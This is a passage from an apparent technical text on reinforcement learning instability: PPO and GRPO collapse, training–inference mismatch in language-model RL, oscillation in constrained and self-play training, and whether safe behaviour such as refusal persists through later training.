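*r* = π_θ(*a*|*s*) / π_old(*a*|*s*)

where π_θ is the policy after the updates so far. The ratio starts at 1 and rises as the action becomes more likely. PPO maximises the average of

min(*rA*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*)

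where *A* is the action's advantage and the clip function keeps *r* between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. GRPO commonly uses the same formula.

Suppose the delivery robot turns left at a junction with probability 0.5, the advantage of turning left is +1, and ε is 0.2. PPO's objective rises to 1.2 as the probability increases to 0.6, then stays constant. Its gradient is zero above 0.6, so it gives no further push to increase the probability of turning left.

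However, clipping only removes the incentive to move the policy further and doesn't limit the size of a step. At the first update on a batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect, and one large step could raise an action's probability from 0.5 to 0.8. The ratio would then be 1.6, and for an action with a positive advantage the gradient would be zero, so it would not bring the probability back down. If the advantage were −1, the gradient would still be active and would push the probability down. PPO therefore corrects a move in the wrong direction but not an overshoot in the right one. Updates for other states can also push the probability further, as with policy churn.

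### Control agents that get worse with more training

In *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning*, Elsayed, Lan and colleagues (2024) credit Dohare and colleagues (2023) with showing that PPO's performance can collapse in longer runs. Elsayed and colleagues saw the same effect in a widely used PPO implementation with its default settings. Averaged over 30 runs, returns gradually fell on several of the simulated robots, but not all.

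One suspected cause is Adam, the usual algorithm for turning gradients into parameter updates. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. By default, the first average keeps 90% of its old value at each update and the second keeps 99.9%, so the second adapts much more slowly. If the gradient suddenly becomes 100 times larger and stays that large, Adam's steps grow to about 6.6 times their normal size within a dozen updates. In this example, the steps never exceed their normal size if both averages keep 90%.

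Dohare and colleagues recommended matching the two rates. In *No Representation, No Trust* (2024), Moalla, Miele and colleagues tested this change and also tried resetting Adam's averages after each batch. Both improved the network's condition on Atari games, but neither prevented collapse.

Elsayed and colleagues tracked an approximate KL divergence between successive policies, the average of (*r* − 1) − log *r*. This divergence rose during training, so updates were moving the policy further from its predecessor despite PPO's clipping. When they applied *weight clipping*, which keeps every network weight within a fixed multiple of its initial range, the divergence stayed small and returns kept improving. Weight clipping also reduced the share of saturated units, whose outputs are stuck near their maximum or minimum. The experiment shows that large weights contribute to the collapse, but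 it doesn't show whether they do so mainly through saturation or through oversized policy changes.

A run can stop improving without having begun to collapse. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of PPO's plateaus to sampling. The loss PPO estimates from its data eventually becomes a poor guide to the true objective, even if the network can still learn.

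### How the network loses track of states

Moalla and colleagues trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robots, with five seeds per setting. They examined the *features*, which are the outputs of the policy network's last hidden layer. The *feature rank* is the number of dimensions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the features across a batch of states. If the rank is 1, the features of all states lie almost on a single line, and the policy has little information to tell the states apart.

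The inputs to this layer grew steadily in every task. The rank eventually fell in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot setups (four robots, each with two types of network unit). Performance collapsed in three games and on three robots. Making more updates on each batch made performance collapse sooner, but policies with fewer updates also collapsed if training lasted long enough.

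After a collapse, most units in the layer gave the same output in every state. In the Atari networks that output was zero, so only the final layer's constant terms determined the policy. The policy then chose among actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every state. A delivery robot with such a policy would be as likely to take a given action at a junction as at a desk.

PPO's clipping can fail to keep the ratio of new to old action probabilities within its limits. Suppose the network has only one working feature, with a value of 1 in state *x* and 3 in state *y*. The policy initially turns left with probability 0.5 in both states, and turning left has a positive advantage in both. With ε = 0.2, clipping removes the gradient from *y* once the probability there reaches 0.6. The probability in *x* is still below 0.6, so updates for *x* continue and also raise the probability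 in *y*. By the time *x* reaches 0.6, *y* has reached 0.77, a ratio of 1.54 when the limit is 1.2. With richer features, an update for one state would have less effect on the other.

In the actual runs, the average of the ratios below the lower clipping limit fell much further around the time of collapse. Where the features were still rich, Moalla and colleagues found no significant relationship between feature quality and these low ratios. Clipping's failure may therefore explain the final collapse better than it explains the slow decline before it.

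The collapsed networks also had trouble learning anything new. Moalla and colleagues took checkpoints from each run and trained them to imitate a randomly initialised network. After the same amount of training, later checkpoints made larger errors, with a sharp rise around the collapse. This helps explain why the policies did not recover, even though the lost behaviour would still have earned reward.

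To test their account, the researchers added a penalty for changing the layer's inputs between the old policy and the new one. With φ denoting these inputs, the penalty is the average of

‖φ_θ(*s*) − φ_old(*s*)‖²

The penalty raised the feature rank, reduced the extreme ratios and eliminated the collapse in two games, each run 15 times. This supports the link between features and collapse, but the penalty may also help simply by slowing changes to the policy. The networks were small and had no normalisation layers, which keep internal values within a stable range, so the results may not apply to large language models.

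### Two engines, two probabilities

During reinforcement learning of a language model, an inference engine generates answers as a series of *tokens* (words or parts of words), and a separate training engine calculates the gradients. Both load the same parameters but do the arithmetic in different orders, so rounding the intermediate results can make their outputs differ. For example, with rounding to three significant digits at each step, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, but adding the fours first gives 1,010.

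The two engines therefore assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This *training–inference mismatch* can be measured as

δ = log π_train(*a*|*s*) − log π_infer(*a*|*s*)

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B in which the inference engine generated "The problem states that", but the training engine's top choice after "states" was a colon and a line break. In another model's training run, the mismatch per token was small on average but reached about 1 for extreme tokens, meaning that one engine's probability was about 2.7 times the other's.

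To isolate the effect of the mismatch, the researchers built an inference engine whose probabilities matched the training engine's exactly. They then trained models with REINFORCE, which makes one update per batch and has no clipping that could hide the mismatch. With an ordinary inference engine, a 30-billion-parameter model improved until about step 280, after which its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its score on competition mathematics fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With matching engines, the reward reached 0.753 and the mathematics score reached 0.534.

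GRPO also needs an old probability for its ratio, which it can either recompute with the training engine or take from what the inference engine recorded. The researchers tried both methods on a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

| Setup | Training reward |
|---|---|
| Matching engines | Stayed around 0.93 |
| Recomputed probabilities | Fell from 0.87 to 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped to almost zero after about step 1,665 |
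| Recorded probabilities | Fell to about 0.4 but did not reach zero |

Recomputing token probabilities distorted the updates differently for tokens with positive and negative advantages, so the errors could build up over time. Using the recorded probabilities corrected the ratio, but the gradient still came from the training engine, and an improvement there didn't always carry over to the engine that generated the answers. In the first ten steps of one run, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the sign of their advantage, compared with none when the engines matched.

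Runs with matching engines also stayed stable with two more seeds. This is strong evidence that an engine mismatch alone can cause a collapse, at least on the mathematics tasks tested.

Numerical differences may also explain why some collapses don't repeat. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a run of the model Gemma 4 in which accuracy and the reward for correct formatting fell to zero. A repeat run with the same seeds did not collapse. Some fast computations on graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order each time, so fixing the seed does not always make a run repeatable.

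### Does mismatch grow during training?

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that mismatch depends on how training proceeds as well as on rounding. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Around step 300, its validation accuracy collapsed and the mismatch rose sharply. The gradients also grew. Gradients normally shrink as a model fits its training problems, so this growth suggests that noise made up an increasing share of them. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the mismatch stayed low and the model was still improving at around step 1,500.

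A lower learning rate reduces noise more than it slows progress. For a small learning rate η and an unbiased gradient estimate, the expected improvement from one update is at least approximately

η‖*g*‖² − ½*L*η²σ²

where *g* is the true gradient, σ² is the variance of the noise, and *L* limits how sharply the return can curve. Dividing η by ten divides the first term by ten and the second by a hundred.

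A low learning rate throughout would waste time early in training, so Zhang and colleagues lowered the rate only after a warning sign, a sudden increase in answer length. In both models they tested, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few steps, around step 100. Numerical errors can build up more in longer answers. Their upper bound on the resulting gradient error grows with the square of the length, so tripling the length raises the bound ninefold.

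Their schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its original value. For the four-billion-parameter model, intervals of 125 and 204 steps prevented the collapse, but an interval of 250 only delayed it. The researchers recommend an interval of about 1.8 times the step at which answers suddenly lengthen. They derived this figure from only two models trained on the same dataset, so it may not hold for other models or datasets.

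These results are compatible with those from the matching engines. Mismatch adds errors to the gradient, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that training then moves the model into regions where small numerical differences have larger effects. Removing the mismatch or taking smaller steps could interrupt this feedback. Using the more precise FP16 number format did not prevent collapse in their test.

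### Why correcting the mismatch is difficult

*Importance sampling* corrects for mismatch by multiplying each token's gradient by π_train/π_infer. In theory this removes the bias in the choice of each token, but a few very large ratios can dominate the update. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the largest discrepancies partly to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks the model uses, which then affects every later layer.

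For one such model, Yu and colleagues calculated that exact correction would raise an upper bound on gradient noise to more than 20 times its uncorrected level. Practical methods therefore cap large ratios or discard the tokens or answers that contain them, which limits the noise but brings back some of the bias.

Tests of these methods have had mixed results. In the experiments with matching engines, capping individual ratios and rejecting answers with a large total mismatch performed almost as well as exact matching. Zhang and colleagues found that only a cap on individual tokens prevented collapse, while most of the other corrections delayed it but made the eventual failure more complete.

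### Which tokens do the damage?

*LongCat-Next* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) attributes a collapse mainly to the many garbled answers that entered the training data. The team was training a model to answer questions about images. As mismatch and randomness increased, garbled tokens began to appear in the model's answers. Training on these tokens raised their probabilities, so the model generated more of them. Two standard corrections for mismatch delayed this by only a few steps.

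Averages over a whole answer can hide a few badly mismatched tokens. If the engines' probabilities differ by a factor of 40 at one token and agree at the other 999, the geometric mean of the ratios is only 1.004. The team therefore discarded any answer in which the engines' probabilities differed too much at a single token, as well as answers with unusually high randomness. Together these filters kept garbled text out of the training data, but using both makes it hard to tell how much the single-token test contributed.

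*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) studies training on answers written by an earlier version of the policy. It attributes collapse mainly to updates on the tokens that follow one the current policy would hardly ever write. The warning sign is a token with a negative advantage that has become far less likely, for example with a ratio of current to original probability below 0.0001. The current policy would hardly ever reach the text after such a token. But the later tokens may have ordinary ratios of their own, so clipping token by token leaves their updates in place.

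*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) explains the failure of clipping differently. When an update makes an unlikely token even less likely, most of the lost probability goes to tokens that were already likely, so the model's choices become less random. Stricter clipping blocks many of these updates. In the experiments, it removed the most extreme policy changes, but randomness did not fall and training still collapsed. Both studies show that clipping unlikely tokens individually is not enough to prevent collapse, but they differ on whether the main harm comes from the text after those tokens or from blocking updates that reduce randomness.

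Models that use external tools can collapse when they start to confuse the special tokens that mark the start of a tool call or the end of a message. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) reports this failure in small models, whose tool calls stopped working despite little sign that the underlying ability had declined. Supervised training on tool use before reinforcement learning stabilised one model, but another still collapsed occasionally.

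*The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) focuses on noise in the gradient. A *baseline* is an amount that a policy-gradient method subtracts from the return to reduce this noise. In tasks where models reasoned with tools, every competing method collapsed, all but one within about 100 steps, while training with the proposed baseline stayed stable throughout. This shows that reducing noise can prevent a collapse, but it doesn't show what made the gradients noisy, so mismatch could still have contributed.

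### When answers lose their variety

*Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available choices:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

In an *entropy collapse*, the policy settles on a narrow set of answers too early, and its entropy falls. Two equally likely choices have an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.06. The opposite happened in *LongCat-Next*, where entropy grew out of control, and in the collapsed Atari policies, which chose actions almost at random.

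Low entropy can stall GRPO, because a group of identical answers provides no learning signal. PPO's clipping can make this worse by letting rare tokens gain only a little probability from each batch, even when they lead to better answers. With ε = 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise a 1% token's probability above 1.2%, while an 80% token can rise to 96%.

*Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes the long training of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Sampling more randomly raised entropy at first, but entropy then kept falling. The team raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.4 and skipped problems that the model always or never solved. They also added a small penalty on the KL divergence from a reference policy and found this more effective at preserving entropy.

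The penalty for moving away from the reference policy can eventually hold back useful changes. Towards the end of the first stage, training became unstable and validation scores fell. The team replaced the reference with a more recent copy of the policy and reset the optimiser, and the scores then improved again. This kept the policy's recent learning, which returning to an earlier checkpoint would have discarded.

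### When the critic misjudges long answers

A language model trained with PPO can lose its ability to reason at length soon after training begins. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned to write long solutions to mathematics problems. Its answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell, although the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

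The researchers traced the problem to the critic. Teams often initialise it from a reward model, which has learned to score complete answers and tends to give unfinished ones lower scores. The estimated value therefore rises as the answer gets longer, even if the solution is no more likely to be correct. PPO calculates each token's advantage as

*A*ₜ = Σ λ*ˡ*[*r*ₜ₊ₗ + *V*(*s*ₜ₊ₗ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ₊ₗ)]

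where *r* is the reward at each step (not the probability ratio), *V* is the critic's estimate, and the sum runs over the rest of the answer. The false increases in *V* accumulate, so early tokens receive advantages that are too high. Yuan and colleagues argue that this bias towards early tokens makes the answers shorter.

The usual setting of λ = 0.95 creates another problem, because the weight of the final reward in the critic's training target shrinks by 5% with each token of distance from the end. At 100 tokens from the end, only 0.6% of that weight remains, so the critic learns little about the value of early steps.

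Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic on answers from a fixed policy. They also set λ to 1 for the critic, which stops the reward from fading, but used a lower λ for the policy to limit noise in its updates. In tests with answers of up to about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO scored 5.6% on competition mathematics, and PPO with both changes scored 41.9%.

A run with critic pretraining but the same λ for the policy and critic scored 29.4%. On three of the four published measures, its results match those of a run with λ = 1 for both networks, so the lower score may reflect noisier policy updates rather than the fading reward. GRPO has no critic, so it avoids both of the critic's problems.

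### Which signals give an early warning?

Average reward may stay stable while a problem is still confined to a small part of the data. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes this in language models that use external tools. The average loss, reward, entropy and KL divergence remained stable while extreme probability ratios became more common in text that followed a tool call. When the researcher restricted what the tools could return, the extreme ratios stopped becoming more common. The experiments were small and short, so they show that a problem can grow without changing the averages, but not how reliably it leads to a collapse.

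Average KL divergence can fail to reveal such a problem because most tokens hardly change. If 9,999 tokens in a batch of 10,000 have a ratio of 1.05 and one has a ratio of 0.001, the extreme token raises the average divergence only from 0.0012 to 0.0018 under Elsayed and colleagues' formula.

KL divergence can also be measured between the wrong pair of policies. In the GRPO run with recomputed probabilities, it stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps while the reward was already falling. It was measured between the training engine's probabilities before and after each update, so it did not include the disagreement between the training and inference engines.

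More specific measurements can reveal these problems:

| Signal | What it can reveal | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Falling feature rank or more inactive units | A control policy is losing the ability to distinguish states, as in the runs of Moalla and colleagues | No exact danger level, and a moderately low rank can be harmless |
| Sudden growth in answer length | Numerical errors may soon increase, as Zhang and colleagues found | Longer answers can also be better answers |
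| Largest mismatch at any token | The engines disagree at a few points that an average would hide, as in *LongCat-Next* | The threshold has to suit the model |
| Very low ratios on tokens with negative advantages | Old answers no longer fit the current policy, as in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* | Clipping these tokens alone does not remove the danger |
| 95th percentile of the size of log *r* after tool calls | Extreme policy changes are becoming more common in one type of text, as in Microsoft's experiments | A problem in fewer than 5% of tokens can still escape notice |
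| Effective sample size | A few tokens dominate the update | The result depends on how many tokens the calculation includes |

The *effective sample size* of a set of weights *w* is (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*². A hundred equal weights give 100, but if one of them is 100 times as large as the others, the result is about 4. In an update over a hundred tokens, the token with that large weight then carries about half of the total weight.

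## Why do policies trained against a constraint or an opponent cycle?

A policy can repeatedly gain and lose a behaviour when training also changes the penalty or opponent it faces. In constrained reinforcement learning, the penalty rises while the policy breaks a limit and falls while it obeys. In self-play, the opponent is usually a copy of the policy. Because each keeps adjusting to the other, the policy and its penalty or opponent can circle a good solution without reaching it. Unlike the oscillation that greedy action choice causes, this can happen even if every value estimate is exact.

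### A limit with a moving price

A constrained problem asks for the policy with the highest return *R*(π) whose average cost *C*(π) is at most a limit *d*. The usual approach combines the two in a *Lagrangian*:

*L*(π, λ) = *R*(π) − λ[*C*(π) − *d*]

The *multiplier* λ is never negative, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price for violating the limit. Training changes the policy to increase *L* and changes the multiplier to decrease it:

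λ ← max(0, λ + η[*C*(π) − *d*])

The price therefore rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while it obeys.

Suppose the delivery robot may cross the carpet on at most half of its trips. Crossing (action A) has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and driving round (action B) has neither. If *p* is the probability of crossing, the Lagrangian is *p* − λ(*p* − 0.5), and each update makes two changes at once:

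*p* ← *p* + η(1 − λ)  and  λ ← λ + η(*p* − 0.5)

with *p* kept between 0 and 1. The table shows a run with η = 0.5.

| Update | Probability of crossing | Multiplier | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.59 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.55 | No |
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.04 | No |
| 11 | 0.22 | 1.73 | Yes |
| 18 | 0.60 | 0.27 | No |

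The robot obeys the limit at first, so the penalty weight λ falls. The combined reward favours crossing when λ is below 1 and driving round when it is above 1, so training alternately rewards and punishes crossing as λ changes. λ starts to rise after the robot breaks the limit at update 4, but it stays below 1 until update 7, so the combined reward still favours crossing until then. The robot breaks the limit from update 4 to update 10, obeys it from update 11 to update 17, and breaks it again at update 18.

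The best permitted policy is *p* = 0.5, with λ = 1. Fixing the multiplier at 1 would not produce that policy, because both actions would then earn a net reward of zero and every value of *p* would be equally good. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) warns against this shortcut, known as the scalarization fallacy.

### Why the updates go round the solution

Let *u* = *p* − 0.5 and *v* = λ − 1 be the distances from the solution. As long as *p* stays between 0 and 1, one update gives

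(*u* − η*v*)² + (*v* + η*u*)² = (1 + η²)(*u*² + *v*²)

Each step is at right angles to the line to the solution, so the pair circles the solution and moves slightly outwards. With η = 0.5, the squared distance grows by 25% per update. Smaller steps slow the spiral but do not reverse it: with η = 0.01, a full turn takes about 630 updates and increases the distance by about 3%. In the robot's case, the spiral stops growing only because a probability cannot go below 0 or above 1.

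Moskovitz and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Within a single run, the walker alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, but the learning curve averaged over several seeds looked stable.

### Good on average, bad at the end

Many guarantees for constrained training concern the average of all the policies in a run. The multiplier's update rule explains why the average can be good while the policies cycle. The multiplier adds up every past violation, so after *K* updates of the robot's policy

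average of (*p* − 0.5) = (λ_*K* − λ₀) / (η*K*)

Because the multiplier stays between about 0.27 and 1.73, the average probability of crossing after 1,000 updates is within 0.0015 of the limit, whatever the latest policy's own probability is. From update 4 to update 17, the average is 0.46, but 7 of these 14 policies break the limit.

*Average-iterate convergence* means that the average of the policies from training approaches a solution, and *last-iterate convergence* means that the latest policy does. Someone who deploys the final checkpoint needs last-iterate convergence. To use the average instead, the owner would have to store every policy and pick one at random for each trip. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy picked this way may seriously violate the limit.

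Averaging the parameters of neural networks does not solve the problem either. Moskovitz and colleagues tested averaging on a two-state task with the same rewards, costs and limit as the robot task. The average converged when the agent stored its policy in a table, but it did not converge to a good policy when the agent used a neural network.

### Making the multiplier respond sooner

In the robot's run, the probability of crossing peaks at updates 6 and 7, but the multiplier peaks only at update 11, about a quarter of a cycle later. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this delay from control engineering. A controller that responds only to the accumulated error, called an integral controller, tends to overshoot in this way. They added two terms:

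λ = α Σ[*C* − *d*] + β[*C* − *d*] + γ(latest change in *C*)

The second term is proportional to the current violation, and the third responds to the cost's rate of change, so it can raise the price before the policy reaches the limit. This is *PID control*, short for proportional, integral and derivative. Without the third term, and with very small steps, the robot's distance from the limit follows

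*ü* + β*u̇* + α*u* = 0

where the dots denote rates of change. This is the equation of a spring with friction β, and the ordinary multiplier has no friction here. Adding a proportional term with β = 1 to the worked example lowers the first peak from 1 to 0.67, and the next is only 0.53.

In other problems, the oscillations can die down without added damping if the return or cost function has the right curvature. Stooke and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that the ordinary method converges under this condition. Other convergence proofs require the multiplier to change much more slowly than the policy, which can allow many violations before the multiplier is large enough. In a robot task from the Safety Gym benchmark, the ordinary multiplier oscillated throughout training, while PID control damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations.

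The *augmented Lagrangian* method of Lu and colleagues also makes the price depend on the current violation. It replaces λ in the policy's reward with

max(0, λ + β[*C* − *d*])

and trains the policy almost to its optimum before changing λ. In the robot's problem, an ordinary multiplier of 0.9 makes crossing every time the best policy. With β = 2, the best policy crosses with probability 0.55, because the price rises as the robot crosses more often. Each update of λ then halves its distance from 1. Starting from λ = 0.6, the successive policies cross with probabilities 0.7, 0.6 and 0.55, without oscillating. They all break the limit slightly, whereas a start from λ = 1.4 gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.45.

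### Looking ahead, or pulling inwards

*Optimistic* updates extrapolate from the last two gradients, using 2*g*ₖ − *g*ₖ₋₁ in place of the current gradient *g*ₖ. This bends the path towards the solution. In the worked example, the robot still breaks the limit from update 3 to update 6, when its probability of crossing peaks at 0.725, but from update 11 that probability stays within 0.04 of 0.5. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that optimistic updates for only the policy or only the multiplier are not enough in general.

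*Regularisation* changes the objective to give it a single solution that attracts nearby points. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, add a bonus for random action choices and a penalty for large multipliers. These terms also move the solution away from the best permitted policy. Weaker terms move it less but damp the cycle more slowly.

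The theorems for these methods make different assumptions. In the table, ε is the permitted error in both the return and the limit.

| Method | Main assumptions | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|
| ReLOAD (optimistic) | Exact values; step size below ½; direct control of how often the agent takes each action in each state | No general rate |
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | Exact values; some policy satisfies the limit with room to spare; every action keeps a minimum probability | About 1/ε⁶ |
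| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | Exact values; room to spare; all optimal policies visit each state equally often; episodes can start in any state | About log²(1/ε), times a constant that depends on the problem |
| Augmented Lagrangian | Policy table; episodes can start in any state; increasingly accurate training between changes of λ | About 1/ε⁶ |

For ε = 0.1, 1/ε⁶ is a million, ignoring constant factors. Ding et al. and Lu et al. each extend their results to simple policies based on fixed features, provided the approximation errors are very small. None of the theorems covers general neural network policies.

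### Do the methods work in practice?

Moskovitz and colleagues tested ReLOAD on five simulated robot tasks with limits on height, speed or joint torque, chosen because they made ordinary methods oscillate. Over eight seeds, ReLOAD ended with a higher average score than the ordinary multiplier, PID control or a fixed multiplier. The score is the reward at the end of training minus a penalty for exceeding the limit, so it doesn't show how often a run broke the limit earlier in training. The walker learned to move forward on its knees, which kept it below the height limit.

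In a version of the game Catch, the agent had to catch falling balls while spending little time on the left side of the screen. With an ordinary multiplier, it alternated between lingering on the left and ignoring the balls that fell there. With ReLOAD, it waited on the right until the last moment, then went to catch the ball.

Ding and colleagues compared four methods on a small problem. An ordinary method oscillated and ended up violating the limit. Their regularised method oscillated briefly before settling, and their optimistic method hardly oscillated and earned the most reward. PID control was also steady but earned far less. All four methods used the same step size, so PID control might have done better with its own tuning.

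The ranking of methods changes with the problem. In the gridworld Cliff World, Lu and colleagues found that ReLOAD oscillated rapidly before converging, while the augmented Lagrangian and Ding and colleagues' regularised method converged smoothly. When the policy had to rely on fixed features, ReLOAD and the regularised method both performed poorly. PPO with an ordinary multiplier did about as well as the augmented Lagrangian in that setting, although it has no guarantee of converging. Ordinary multipliers can therefore cause cycling, but do not always do so.

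Researchers are still working on the problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates and offsets disturbances, with PID control as a special case. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies neural networks that give each state its own multiplier. These networks can oscillate even more, partly because of catastrophic forgetting. When the policy stops visiting a dangerous state, later updates can erase the penalty that kept it away.

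### Why extreme limits rarely cause cycles

Cycles mainly occur with intermediate limits, which the policy can both exceed and undershoot. Moskovitz and colleagues explain this by considering the two extremes. If the robot may never cross the carpet, the limit *d* is 0. The cost can't be negative, so the multiplier never falls. It rises until the robot stops crossing, then stays high. If the robot may cross on every trip, *d* is 1 and the cost can never exceed it, so the multiplier falls to zero and the robot always crosses.

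Moskovitz and colleagues found that the limits in one widely used set of constrained tasks were extreme enough to avoid oscillation. A method that is stable on that benchmark may therefore still cycle under an intermediate limit.

### Forgetting how to beat an old opponent

A constrained problem is a game in which training updates the policy to raise *L* and the multiplier to lower it. In *self-play*, both players are policies, and the agent learns by playing against its latest version. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) uses rock-paper-scissors to explain how this can lead to cycling. An agent that prefers rock loses to paper, so training moves it to paper, then to scissors, and eventually back to rock.

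In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that switches from paper to scissors can no longer beat a player who always chooses rock, so the switch is a loss event for that ability. The reward causes the loss because scissors beats an opponent that plays paper, while paper only draws, and training no longer includes a rock player that would beat scissors.

*Fictitious self-play* trains each new policy against a uniform mixture of all previous ones. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, this mixture converges to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time.

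This is again a guarantee about an average. If the first policy plays rock, the best reply is paper. Paper is still the best reply to a pool of one rock and one paper policy, but scissors is better once the pool contains one rock and three paper policies. The newest policy keeps switching between pure strategies, though less and less often, while the pool approaches equal thirds of rock, paper and scissors. Policies can escape this cycle in larger games, because a single policy that observes its opponent and adapts may learn to beat many strategies.

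### AlphaStar's pool of opponents

AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained against a pool of frozen past versions. A uniform pool wastes many games on opponents that the agent almost always beats. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, therefore chose each opponent *B* for agent *A* with a probability proportional to

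(1 − P[*A* beats *B*])*ᵏ*

where *k* controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. With *k* = 2 and win rates of 100%, 80% and 40% against three opponents, the agent never plays the first, plays the second in 10% of games and the third in 90%. If it forgets how to beat the first, that opponent returns to its training. The main agents played 50% of their games against this weighted pool and 35% against current agents. The other 15% were against past versions that they could no longer beat and past agents trained to exploit them.

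Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents in a simplified setting with one map and one match-up. They measured forgetting by the agent's lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Worst win rate against past versions | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 46% | 1,519 |
| Uniform pool | 69% | 1,143 |
| Weighted pool | 70% | 1,273 |
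| Half latest version, half weighted pool | 71% | 1,540 |

Self-play alone produced a strong agent, but it forgot more than the agent trained against the uniform pool. The uniform-pool agent was 376 points weaker, which corresponds to winning about 10% of games against the self-play agent. Combining self-play with the weighted pool reduced forgetting while keeping the agent strong.

A pool of past versions contains only strategies the agent has already encountered. AlphaStar's training therefore also included *exploiters*, agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole pool. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,824.

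In the full 44-day run, the Nash equilibrium over all saved players put most of its weight on recent ones, which suggests that new agents kept most of their ability to beat old ones. The pool may not be the only cause, because training also penalised the agents for departing from a policy that imitated human players.

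## Does safe behaviour survive further training that does not reward it?

Safe behaviour often persists after the training that produced it ends, but later training can also remove much of it, even when the new reward is unrelated to safety. The delivery robot would be in this situation if its owner penalised it for crossing carpets, then dropped the penalty and trained it only for punctuality on routes where crossing the carpet saves no time.

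### Goals that outlast their reward

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether old goals persist in small agents that search mazes for coloured shapes. They trained 12 agents with PPO, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. They then trained copies of each agent on eight goals, producing another 96 agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps and rewarded the agent only for reaching the current goal.

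The training mazes contained no object except the goal, so an agent that still preferred black diamonds lost no reward for that preference while learning to find red crosses. To see which preferences remained, Brown and Young placed all 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which object each agent reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and included a colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on.

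Features of the first goal still attracted agents after the second stage, even when the second goal shared neither its colour nor its shape. When the two goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more strongly and came to value the new goal's other feature less than they otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model that adjusts a few values during training. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of a value for its colour and one for its shape, and training raises both equally until the goal is worth 1. After training on black diamonds, "black" and "diamond" are each worth 0.5. Training on red crosses then raises "red" and "cross" to 0.5 and does not change the old values. If the new goal is instead a red diamond, "diamond" already gives it a value of 0.5, so training adds 0.25 to each feature, which brings "diamond" to 0.75 and "red" to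 0.25.

In this model, an old preference persists because the new reward neither strengthens nor weakens it. Features in a language model are harder to separate, and training on one task can interfere with behaviour on another.

### Equal progress in mathematics, unequal loss of refusal

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, show that two models can look equally safe and still respond very differently to the same neutral training. They copied a partly trained language model with one billion parameters and varied the text used for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. One copy trained on ordinary web pages, and another on safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. The same supervised fine-tuning then taught both to refuse harmful requests, and afterwards they scored within about a point of each other on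 refusal, instruction following and general ability.

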